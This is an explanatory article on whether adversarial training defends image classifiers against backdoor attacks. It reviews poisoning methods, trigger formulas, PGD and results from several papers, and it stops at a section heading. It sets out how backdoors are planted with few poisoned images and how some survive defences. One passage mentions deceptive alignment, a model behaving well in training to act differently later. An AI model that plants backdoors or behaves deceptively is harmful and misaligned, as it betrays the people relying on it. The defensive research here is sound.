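# Adversarial training as a defence against backdoor attacks, in images and beyond

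## What are backdoor attacks and adversarial training, and why might one stop the other?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The model then gives an answer the attacker picked in advance. Adversarial training teaches a model to answer correctly on inputs that a search procedure has altered to make it fail. Researchers developed it to defend against adversarial examples, where the attacker alters only the input and not the model. Since about 2020, they have disagreed over whether it also helps against backdoors. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and the basic ideas are easiest to see there.

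### Planting a backdoor

Most later work starts from the construction in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). One of its targets was a network that detects American road signs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The attacker takes some training pictures of stop signs, pastes a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changes the pictures' label from "stop" to "speed limit", and adds them to the training data. The attacker does not change the network design that the customer specified.

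Training now runs as usual, adjusting the network to lower its average error over all the examples, including the altered pictures. The easy way to get the altered pictures "right" is to treat the yellow square as evidence for "speed limit" that outweighs everything else in the picture. Gu and colleagues found traces of this in their road-sign networks, where some groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present.

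The backdoored network scored 89.3% on ordinary signs, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who checks such a model on held-out pictures will not notice the backdoor, because none of those pictures contains the square.

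The attacker needs to poison only a few pictures. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that 75 mislabelled images among 50,000 were enough. For face recognition, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed about 50 poisoned photographs in a training set of some 600,000. The method still works. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) reports that the BadNets patch succeeded on 99.83% of test cases against a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input.

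### Dirty labels, clean labels and the shape of the trigger

The road-sign attack is a form of dirty-label poisoning, and its weakness is that the poisoned images carry false labels. Turner and colleagues hid 100 such images among 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst matches, where a person inspecting them would clearly see that the labels were wrong.

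Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving the labels correct. An attacker who wants the model to classify any image with the trigger as a bird adds the trigger only to pictures of birds. But a model can already recognise a bird from its shape and plumage, so it can fit these pictures without learning much about the trigger. When Turner and colleagues tried this without altering the images further, poisoning a quarter of the target class raised the attack's success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes. They then distorted the images slightly before adding the trigger, which made the content hard to classify and the trigger the easiest cue. With 75 such images, the attack exceeded 50% success on half the classes.

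Clean labels can also be the more realistic assumption. In malware detection, for example, an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus tools supply the labels (NIST, 2025).

Triggers differ in shape as well. A patch trigger replaces a small region of the image. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write the triggered image x′ as

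x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A whole-image trigger changes the entire picture a little. The standard example is the blended trigger of Chen and colleagues, who mixed a Hello Kitty cartoon, or a sheet of random noise, into each photograph:

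x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · t

The blend ratio α sets how visible the pattern is. Suppose a pixel of brightness 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, lies under a pattern pixel of brightness 200. Pasting the pattern changes the pixel's brightness to 200, while blending it with α = 0.1 changes the brightness to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110.

The attacker can also use a faint trigger in the training data, which someone might inspect, and a strong one at test time. Chen and colleagues blended a pair of purple sunglasses into 57 training photographs at α = 0.2, which made the glasses hard to see. They then tested with the glasses at full strength, as if the attacker were wearing them, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

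### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters at test time, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model answer wrongly. A trustworthy trainer may have trained the model on clean data with correct labels. The attacker exploits mistakes the model already makes, and has to search for an alteration that works.

A backdoor attacker acts twice, first poisoning the training data and later presenting the trigger. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data. In return, the attacker can choose the trigger. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition without a backdoor by using adversarial spectacle frames, but they had to design a special pair for each wearer. Chen and colleagues point out that with a backdoor, the glasses can be an ordinary pair, and anyone who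 knows which pair to wear can use them.

### Adversarial training, and one step of it in numbers

The usual formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the loss L small on average, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on an image x with label y. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside that average:

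min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part of the formula, the opponent picks the alteration δ that makes the loss on each image as large as possible. The trainer then adjusts θ to make that worst-case loss small, averaged over the data (the E). The opponent can only choose alterations from S, the perturbation set. For images, S usually contains every alteration that changes no pixel by more than a budget ε (an ℓ∞ bound), but it could instead contain small shifts, rotations or warps. If the trainer gets the worst-case loss close to zero, no alteration in S can fool the model on the training images, but alterations outside S still might.

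Nobody can try every δ, so the opponent searches by projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

x′ ← Π( x′ + s · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and s is the step size. The projection Π then returns any pixel changed by more than the budget to the nearest allowed value.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. If three pixels in an image have brightnesses 120, 200 and 64, their permitted ranges are 112–128, 192–208 and 56–72. The search starts at a random point inside these ranges, say 127, 195 and 64. If the gradient has signs +, − and +, the first step gives 129, 193 and 66. The first value is over its limit, so the projection returns it to 128 and leaves the other two unchanged. If the signs are the same next time, the step gives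 130, 191 and 68, which the projection changes to 128, 192 and 68. After seven steps, the trainer uses the altered image, with its original label, as the training example.

This takes a lot of computation, since every image needs seven extra gradient computations each time the network trains on it. It also lowers accuracy. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Against a 20-step PGD attack, it still classified only 45.8% correctly. These figures are from 2017, but in 2025 NIST still listed lower accuracy on clean data and heavy computation as the method's usual drawbacks.

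### Two numbers for judging a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the attacker's target class. A defence should keep clean accuracy high and bring the attack success rate close to zero. The counts below are invented for a test set of 1,000 signs. Of these, 300 are speed-limit signs, and the attacker wants the other 700 to be misclassified as speed-limit signs.

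| Model | Clean images correct (of 1,000) | Clean accuracy | Triggered images classified as "speed limit" (of 700) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 940 | 94% | 14 | 2% |
| Backdoored | 935 | 93.5% | 665 | 95% |
| Backdoored, then defended | 850 | 85% | 35 | 5% |

We count 700 images instead of 1,000 because we follow Turner and colleagues, who count only images that do not already belong to the target class. Not every paper specifies this, but it affects the rate. If the honest model also classifies 285 of the 300 real speed-limit signs correctly with the square on them, then counting all 1,000 images gives it an "attack success rate" of 29.9%, even though it has no backdoor. A low rate shows that the model no longer classifies triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, but it might be classifying them as warning signs instead.

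### Why it might work, and why it might not

Gao and colleagues describe a common belief that adversarial training should stop backdoor attacks because it makes a model keep its answer when someone alters the image. Adding a trigger alters the image, so the model should also keep its answer when the trigger appears.

If the trigger lies inside the perturbation set, it follows almost by logic that adversarial training should stop the backdoor. Suppose the trigger changes no pixel by more than ε. Then the clean and triggered stop signs are within ε of each other, so no model can answer "stop" for every image within ε of the first and "speed limit" for every image within ε of the second. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) sets out this contradiction and avoids it by requiring only that *most* small alterations leave the answer unchanged. A CIFAR-10 image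 has 3,072 colour values, and random noise will almost never push them all in the direction of the trigger, so a model can resist noise and still have a backdoor. Adversarial training is stricter, because PGD searches for the worst alteration rather than a typical one. But the search can miss it, and the network of Mądry and colleagues still failed on more than half of the test images within its own budget, so a small trigger could survive.

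Many triggers fall outside the set. A black or white patch pixel pasted over mid-grey changes the brightness by about 127, roughly sixteen times the budget of 8. A 3 × 3 patch is therefore very large by the measure that the training uses, even though it covers only nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Blended triggers fall in between. A blend ratio of α can change a pixel by at most α × 255, which guarantees a change within the budget of 8 only when α is about 0.03 or less. Some recent attacks do use small changes, such as the clean-label trigger in *Checkerboard* (2026), which keeps to a small ℓ∞ budget for stealth. Smaller triggers can be less effective, though. In one comparison in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, a trigger limited to a change of 16 per pixel succeeded on 80.67% of test cases, well below the success rate of the pasted patch.

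The defender can enlarge the set or choose another kind, but must do so without knowing the trigger. Another problem is that the label y in the min-max formula comes from the dataset, where a poisoned stop sign is labelled "speed limit". Adversarial training on poisoned data therefore protects the attacker's label along with the others, and Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that it can make a backdoor stronger.

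From the start, Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to pick out particular properties of inputs and treat those inputs specially. A model that has learned "yellow square means speed limit" has, in a sense, correctly learned a pattern in its training data.

### Three uses of the method

Researchers have tried adversarial training against backdoors in three situations, which differ in what the defender has to work with.

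Gao and colleagues study a defender who has a dataset that may contain poisoned examples and has not yet trained a model. The defender wants to train a sound model on this data without first finding the poisoned examples or needing a separate clean dataset.

In other cases, the defender has a finished model that already contains a backdoor. To repair such a model, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, search for adversarial examples for that model, give them their correct labels, and train the model further on them. This relies on the search finding alterations that affect the model in much the same way as the trigger does.

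Defence is hardest when a model may hide some unwanted behaviour and nobody knows what it would be or what would trigger it. An attacker might have planted the behaviour, or it might have arisen in training, as in deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training in order to act differently later. The defender of an image classifier knows that any backdoor will lead to one of ten or a hundred classes, but a language model can produce any text, and searching all its possible inputs is infeasible. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, therefore kept the min-max objective but applied δ to the model's internal activations instead of its input, on the hypothesis that a failure may be easier to provoke there than by finding the input that triggers it.

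## Does adversarial training on poisoned images keep a backdoor out or strengthen it?

Adversarial training on a whole image dataset that may be poisoned can keep a backdoor out of a classifier or strengthen it, depending on the trigger. The standard recipe, which allows changes of up to 8 per pixel, makes backdoors easier to plant when the trigger is a small opaque patch, but removes most backdoors whose triggers spread faintly over the whole image. Experiments from 2020 to 2024 support both findings, though a faint, whole-image trigger from 2025 survives the training.

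### Small patches get stronger

Weng and colleagues produced the first clear evidence of harm. They trained two networks of the same design, one normally and one on PGD examples, on each of three datasets: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Their attack was clean-label and deliberately weak. They pasted a sticker into the bottom-right corner of images from the target class, 3 × 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 for ImageNet. They left out the distortion that Turner and colleagues had used to make clean-label attacks work, so that it could not interfere with the adversarial training.

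The reported poisoned share is 5% of training examples. For ImageNet, this must mean 5% of the target class, because one class holds only about 0.1% of the images.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
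| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The most striking results are in the ImageNet rows, where the sticker had almost no effect after ordinary training but worked as an attack about two times in three after adversarial training.

Adversarial training still raised the attack success rate under most of the changes that Weng and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, the rate rose from 31.1% to 69.8% with a single-pixel trigger, from 15.2% to 88.9% with only 1% of examples poisoned, and from 31.4% to 95.1% with the sticker in a random corner. They also tried interval bound propagation, a training method that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over all allowed perturbations instead of searching for harmful ones. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of examples poisoned, it raised attack success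 from 81.8% to 100%, while clean accuracy dropped from 88.7% to 50.8%.

### Strong features and weak ones

Weng and colleagues drew saliency maps for their ImageNet networks, showing how strongly each pixel affects the prediction. The adversarially trained network relied more on features that a person would recognise. This fits an earlier finding that natural images contain many faint patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny alteration can destroy, and that adversarial training teaches a network to stop using them. The network then depends on features too strong for adversarial perturbations to erase, such as a pasted trigger. The trigger looks the same in every poisoned image and comes with the target label, and a perturbation budget of 8 is too small to change it much.

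An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "bird" and a negative total means "not a bird". Each of a hundred ordinary pixels has a value of +0.02 in a picture of a bird and −0.02 in any other picture. One more pixel is the trigger, which has a value of 1.0 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The attacker has switched it on in 5% of the training images, all of them pictures of birds.

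If every pixel has a weight of 1, a picture of a bird scores 100 × 0.02 = 2.0 and a picture of a car scores −2.0. Adding the trigger to the car picture raises its score to −1.0, which still means "not a bird", so the attack fails.

If an opponent can move every pixel by up to 0.03, each natural pixel in a bird picture can fall from 0.02 to −0.01, and the hundred of them together can fall from 2.0 to −1.0. Weight on those pixels can now mislead the classifier, so the trainer does best to set it to zero. The trigger pixel can fall only from 1.0 to 0.97. A classifier that keeps weight on the trigger alone will call a car a bird whenever the trigger is present. Real photographs also contain strong natural features, such as the outline of a wing, that changes of 0.03 can't erase, which is why clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 79.3% and not to the level of guessing.

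The same arithmetic can also help the defender. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who uses no trigger and aims only to ruin a classifier's accuracy by slightly altering correctly labelled training images. The paper models the data as having one strong feature of size 1 and many weak ones of size η. An attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse every weak feature, so that it points to the wrong class. A classifier trained on this data in the ordinary way learns the reversed features and does badly on clean images. The best robust linear classifier uses only the strong feature, which the attacker could not reverse.

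Tao and colleagues also prove that, whatever the data look like, a model's average loss on the original images is at most its worst-case loss on the altered ones, as long as the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. If the attacker moved an image by no more than ε, the original lies within ε of the altered version. The region that adversarial training searches therefore includes the original, so the highest loss in that region is at least the loss on the original. The guarantee disappears if the defender's budget is too small, and the bound becomes loose if the budget is too large. The guarantee also covers only clean-label changes within the budget, so it does not apply to a pasted sticker.

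So adversarial training resists poison hidden in weak features but helps poison placed in a strong one. The NeurIPS reviewers of Weng and colleagues' paper wanted it to make roughly this claim. They thought the phenomenon was worth publishing but doubted that "trade-off" described it well. In their reading, robust models rely on different features from ordinary models and therefore learn triggers that always appear with the correct label.

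The paper's own results support the reviewers. If robustness traded off against backdoor resistance, one would rise only as the other fell. Weng and colleagues also tested denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, adding these layers without adversarial training left accuracy under PGD attack at 0% but raised the backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 99.6%. On MNIST, combining them with adversarial training gave 90.6% accuracy under attack, while the backdoor succeeded 20.8% of the time, only slightly more than the 17.2% for the plain network.

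The strong-feature account also has gaps. One trigger that Weng and colleagues tested removes only the blue from a small square. They class it as a non-robust feature, which adversarial training should discourage, yet its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4% under adversarial training. A stronger trigger doesn't always help the attacker either, even in ordinary training. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reports tests of a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, trained on CIFAR-10 images with a 2 × 2 corner patch. As the patch in the training images became stronger, attack success rose and then fell. This may be because a very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that they influence the model less.

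### The budget and the amount of poison

Gao and colleagues suspected that the bad results came from testing too narrow a range of settings. They pasted a 3 × 3 checkerboard onto 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, kept the correct labels, and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with pixel budgets from 4 to 16. Up to a budget of 12, larger budgets made the attack more successful, as Weng and colleagues had found, until it worked 100% of the time with clean accuracy near 80%. At 16, attack success dropped to almost zero, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%, which few people would accept when ordinary training gives about 95%.

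Gao and colleagues were not quite fair in concluding that the earlier findings were incomplete because Weng's group had ignored the budget. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 run at a budget of 16 in which the attack still succeeded 100% of the time, with clean accuracy down to 62.8%. On ImageNet at the same budget, it succeeded 70.2% of the time. The two groups used different networks, training settings and amounts of poison (5% in one case and 0.5% in the other).

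The toy calculation suggests why the amount of poisoning should matter. Weight on the trigger pixel helps only on poisoned images, where it adds 1.0 per unit. It hurts on every image, because the opponent can move that pixel by the full budget of 0.03 whether or not the trigger is there. With 5% of images poisoned, a unit of weight gains 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.05 on average and loses 0.03, so training keeps it. With 1% poisoned, it gains 0.01 and still loses 0.03, so training removes it. Raising the budget above 0.05 would also remove it in the 5% case.

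These numbers do not hold for real networks. The patch in Gao's experiment still worked at a budget of 12 (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1) with only 0.5% of images poisoned. The direction still seems right, though. *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) trained networks at a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 sets with between 0.1% and 10% of images poisoned, and found that adversarial training could suppress even patch triggers when the poisoned share was low.

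### Choosing the perturbation to fit the trigger

Gao and colleagues' more useful finding concerns the kind of perturbation. Besides changing pixel values, they tried spatial perturbations, which warp the image by moving pixels slightly without changing their values. As before, the search follows the gradient to the small warp that raises the loss most, and the network then trains on the warped image.

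| Trigger | Training on pixel changes | Training on small warps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | Attack succeeds up to a budget of 12; near 0% at 16, with clean accuracy of about 70% | Near 0%, with clean accuracy of about 85% |
| Hello Kitty blend | 4.56% at a budget of 4, with clean accuracy of 87.17% | About 80% |
| Faint sinusoidal stripes | Near 0% at a budget of 12, with clean accuracy of about 78% | Backdoor remains |
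| Smooth warp of the whole image (WaNet) | Removed | Removed |

Gao and colleagues conjecture that warping works against patches because it distorts their pattern. A checkerboard is especially vulnerable, since a shift of half a pixel blends neighbouring black and white squares into grey. A cartoon spread across the whole picture is still recognisable after a small warp. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues added the striped trigger and a test on ten ImageNet classes, and saw the same trend.

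In these first experiments, the patch came with correct labels and the Hello Kitty blend with false ones, so the labels might have caused the difference. Zhao and Wressnegger's results rule this out, because they used false labels for both triggers. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and adversarial training at a pixel budget of 8, the patch succeeded 100% of the time and the blend 3.37%.

The toy calculation fails for the blended trigger, where adversarial training cut attack success from 98.47% to 4.56%. At the blend ratio of 0.1 that Gao and colleagues used, the cartoon changes pixels by up to 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. An opponent with a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, would leave up to 0.084 of that change in place, so the calculation predicts that the network should learn the blended trigger as readily as it learns a patch.

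The faint cartoon changes each pixel by at most 0.1, and by that much only where the cartoon is white and the photograph black, or the reverse. Elsewhere the change is smaller and varies from picture to picture. The toy example assumes that the trigger pixel is always 0 in clean images, so any change stands out, but in a photograph the cartoon lies over natural light and shade that vary by much more than 0.1.

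*Checkerboard* gives a way to measure this. It scores a trigger δ by

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ is the covariance of natural images, a table of how much pixels vary and how far they vary together. A change counts for more in a direction in which natural images hardly vary, and for less in a direction in which they vary a lot. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a fine pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel scores high and a large smooth shape scores low. With the alternating pattern, ordinary training on just 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, none changed by more than 10 per pixel, gave 95.72% attack success. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* likewise reports that attacks work best along low-variance directions. On this account, the Hello Kitty trigger is weak for its size, which would explain why a small budget removes it. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.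 They did vary the blend ratio, and found that a budget of 8 removed nearly all of the backdoor up to a ratio of 0.15. At 0.2 it greatly reduced attack success but did not eliminate it.

### Is the search worth its cost?

Random noise and random warps take almost no computation to produce, unlike worst-case perturbations, which require a search. Gao and colleagues therefore compared training on random and worst-case perturbations at similar clean accuracy. Against the patch attack, training on worst-case warps left an attack success rate of 3.03% at 84.21% clean accuracy, while training on random warps left 44.98% at 83.68%. Against the blend attack, training on worst-case pixel changes left a success rate of 4.56%, while training on random noise left 56.86% with about the same loss of clean accuracy.

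Random perturbations can get closer if the defender gives up more accuracy. Stronger random warps cut the patch attack's success rate to 9.89%, with clean accuracy at 80.49%. But the strongest random warps tested did worse on both measures, with 14.23% attack success and 63.92% clean accuracy. Searching for perturbations therefore improves the defence here, at least when the search covers the right kind of alteration.

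A little randomness does help. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues mixed the worst-case perturbation u with a random one v:

x′ = x + β · u + (1 − β) · v

With β = 0.9, clean accuracy rose by one or two points and attack success hardly changed. With β = 0.6, the defence stopped working in most cases.

### Composite adversarial training

Because a defender does not know which trigger the attacker chose, Gao and colleagues both warp every image and change its pixels, a method they call composite adversarial training. For each batch, the method finds and applies the most damaging small warp, then finds and adds the most damaging pixel changes to the warped image. The network trains on the result with whatever label the dataset gives.

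The preprint reports results for seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 97.24% of the time on average, and accuracy on clean images was 94.41%. Composite training, with a pixel budget of only 2 and a small warp, reduced average attack success to 2.44% and clean accuracy to 81.60%. The most successful attack against it, a blended pattern of random noise, worked 5.48% of the time. Training with either kind of perturbation alone failed against at least one type of trigger.

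Other defences gave less consistent results. Anti-backdoor learning, which looks for images that the network learns suspiciously fast and then makes it unlearn them, averaged 61.16%, with results ranging from 0% to 98.83%. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a finished model using a small set of clean images, averaged 7.77% and kept clean accuracy at 88.20%. A defender who has trustworthy images might reasonably prefer it to composite training, which needs no clean images but lowers accuracy by another six or seven points.

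Composite training does less well on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it cut the average attack success rate from 97.85% to 5.46%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%. The random-noise blend attack still succeeded 22.88% of the time. Anti-backdoor learning cut that attack's success rate to 0.08%, and pruning inactive neurons cut it to 0.34%.

Poisoning more of the data also weakens the defence. Even with the larger perturbations used in the journal version (a pixel budget of 4), adversarial training could not fully remove a patch backdoor when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of CIFAR-10. Attacks with the striped trigger also still succeeded more than 10% of the time. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to control so much of a dataset, which is reasonable when the data comes from many sources but less so when it comes from a single supplier.

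The preprint also describes an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker looks for small changes to the training images that will make a network trained adversarially on them assign triggered images to the target class. Judging any set of changes properly would mean training a whole network, so Gao and colleagues used an approximation called gradient matching. They adjusted the poisoned images until a training step on them would move the network in nearly the same direction as a step that installs the backdoor directly.

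The attack succeeded only 2.49% of the time against adversarial training at a budget of 8, when it could change pixels by up to 16. This is weak evidence that the defence is secure, because the attack succeeded only 48.68% of the time against a network with no defence. Gao and colleagues attribute the attack's weakness to the difficulty of the optimisation. The test also targeted training on pixel changes, not the composite method. An attacker who knew that a defender was using this training at a budget of 8 would not need any optimisation, since Zhao and Wressnegger got 100% success against it by pasting a patch.

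### Filtering the data first

Patches cause most of the problems for ordinary adversarial training, so a defender might try to remove the patched images before training. Weng and colleagues tested two filters that flag images with unusual neuron activations, and the results were discouraging. On ImageNet, a filter based on spectral signatures, which ranks images by how far their activations lie from the class average, cut the success rate of a dirty-label sticker from 98.1% to 0.1% in ordinary, non-adversarial training. With a clean-label sticker and adversarial training, it cut the success rate only from 65.4% to 58.7%. About half of the images it removed were not poisoned.

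Repair after training, however, worked better on adversarially trained networks. Weng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model and then trains the model to ignore it. After this repair, attacks using a complex watermark on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 39.3% of the time against an ordinary network and 1.2% of the time against an adversarially trained one. The trigger reconstructed from the adversarially trained network also looked more like the real one, which makes sense if that network had learned the trigger as a visible shape.

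Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary networks faced dirty-label attacks and the robust networks faced clean-label attacks, which are harder to filter with either kind of training. On CIFAR-10, the spectral filter also failed in both conditions, leaving 98.9% attack success with ordinary training and 97.1% with adversarial training.

Zhao and Wressnegger found a filter that suits adversarial training better, because it uses the patch's strength to detect poisoned images. They first train an ordinary network on all the data, including the poisoned images, for 20 epochs (passes through the training set). They then attack every training image with a small pixel budget of 2. Most clean images change class easily under this attack, but images with a patch don't because the trigger keeps their predictions fixed. The method discards the images whose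 class is hard to change, choosing the cut-off automatically from the spread of the losses, and trains a new network adversarially on the rest at a budget of 8.

The filter misses the faint whole-image triggers, but adversarial training can defend against them. The table shows four of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the images poisoned at the start.

| Attack | Poisoned share after filtering | Attack success, adversarial training alone | Attack success, filtering and adversarial training |
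|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.13% | 100% | 1.26% |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 0.32% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Hello Kitty blend | 10.04% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| Smooth warp (WaNet) | 11.52% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

Both steps were needed. An ordinary network trained on the filtered Hello Kitty data still had a backdoor that worked 99.95% of the time. With the varying trigger, the few poisoned images that remained after filtering, about one in 300, were enough to give an ordinary network a backdoor that worked 99.93% of the time.

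Across all seven attacks, the combination averaged 3.00% attack success and 82.90% clean accuracy, about half a point below adversarial training alone. Attack success averaged 1.29% on a set of German traffic signs and 1.83% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. Four rival methods that train on poisoned data without any clean images had clean accuracy of around 88% to 91% on CIFAR-10, but at least one attack succeeded more than half the time against each of them.

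The filter can discard a lot of good data, including about half of the traffic-sign images when none were poisoned. Accuracy on the traffic signs was still only about two points lower than with adversarial training on the full set. Very heavy poisoning also caused problems. With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by the warping attack, which adds two noisy decoy images for every poisoned one, attack success was 14.28% and clean accuracy fell to 72.17%.

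### Training on simulated poison

All the methods so far defend against bad inputs at test time and rely on this carrying over to bad training data. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) train the network against poisoned data instead. In each batch, they set some images aside as targets and pick a wrong label for them. They then run a known poisoning attack for a few steps on the other images, altering them so that training on them would push the network towards giving the targets that wrong label. Finally, they train the network on all the images with their original labels, so that it learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison aimed at them.

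Most of the tests involve targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants one particular image misclassified and uses no trigger. One such attack, gradient matching, succeeded in 90% of 20 trials against an undefended network and in none against the defended one. The tests also included a hidden-trigger backdoor, whose poisoned images contain only small changes and do not show the patch that will appear at test time. Its success rate fell from 55.59% to 24.78% when the defender simulated the same attack in training, and to 3.32% when the defender simulated gradient matching instead, so the defender did not have to guess the attacker's method.

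Training on simulated poison improves on ordinary adversarial training mainly in accuracy. In a test where only the network's last layer trained on poisoned data, adversarial training at a budget of 8 left 5% attack success and 77.80% clean accuracy. Training on simulated poison left 10% and 88.64%, but 20 trials are too few to tell whether the difference in attack success is real. Two simple filters did better than both. They stopped every attack, kept accuracy above 91%, and took less than ten minutes instead of forty. Geiping and colleagues point out that this attack is easy to filter because it clusters many poisoned images around one target.

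Visible patches were again hard to defend against. The researchers put a 4 × 4 patch on 5% of the training images, either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo. Searching for the worst patch during training took about six hours and barely helped. The attack success rate was 62.70% for the checkerboard and 79.86% for the logo, compared with 69.89% and 79.68% with no defence. CutMix, a common technique that pastes a random piece of another image into a training image, took no longer than ordinary training. It reduced the success rate of both attacks to about 26%, with clean accuracy above 91%.

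Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found worst-case perturbations better than random ones and CutMix unsatisfactory. The labels explain part of the difference. Geiping and colleagues patched images within the target class, and Gao and colleagues also found that CutMix weakened clean-label patches, though it failed to stop dirty-label ones. The search explains the rest. Following the gradient easily improves a small warp but does not easily find the best content and position for a patch, and the network learns little from poor patches.

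### A faint trigger that survives

Evidence up to 2024 suggested that adversarial training on pixel changes removes triggers spread faintly over the whole image. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, an attack called Grond. Its trigger is a single faint pattern, the same for every image, which the attacker computes by running PGD on a separate model until the pattern pushes images in general towards the target class. The attacker adds it to images of that class and leaves their labels correct. During training, the attacker also repeatedly shrinks the weights that respond most strongly to the trigger. This spreads the backdoor through the network, so it can't be detected by finding a small group of neurons responsible for it.

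Xu and colleagues tested adversarial training against the Grond backdoor attack because its trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. Training made a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 more robust to adversarial examples, raising its accuracy under PGD attack from 3.82% to 62.24%, but the backdoor's success rate only fell from 98.04% to 89.69%. On DenseNet121, the success rate fell further, from 81.07% to 64.30%, but the backdoor still worked most of the time.

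The strong-feature account explains this case better than the rule about whole-image triggers. According to Xu and colleagues, the pattern contains information about the target class and works across different network designs. It resembles a natural backdoor, a pattern that pushes a model towards one class even though nobody planted it. A network that learns robust features of birds may well learn a pattern built from those features. The Hello Kitty cartoon is unrelated to the target class, and a network can ignore it without doing worse on clean images.

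Grond assumes a more powerful attacker than the other experiments in this section, one who controls the training process as well as the data. It was also tested against adversarial training on only three convolutional networks, all on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues planted the same backdoor in vision transformers with up to about 300 million parameters, but tested those only against defences that fine-tune a model after it has been trained. The largest experiment in this section on adversarial training with poisoned images is the one Weng and colleagues ran on ImageNet in 2020, in which the attack became more successful.

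## Can adversarial examples remove a backdoor that is already in an image model?

In small image classifiers, adversarial examples can remove most of the backdoors that researchers have tried, even when the defender has never seen the trigger. The defender usually needs some clean images, but far fewer than are needed to train a network. The repair takes a few minutes and typically lowers accuracy on clean images by one to four percentage points. It can fail when the trigger changes images in a way that the search for adversarial examples can't reproduce.

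### Adversarial examples land in the attacker's class

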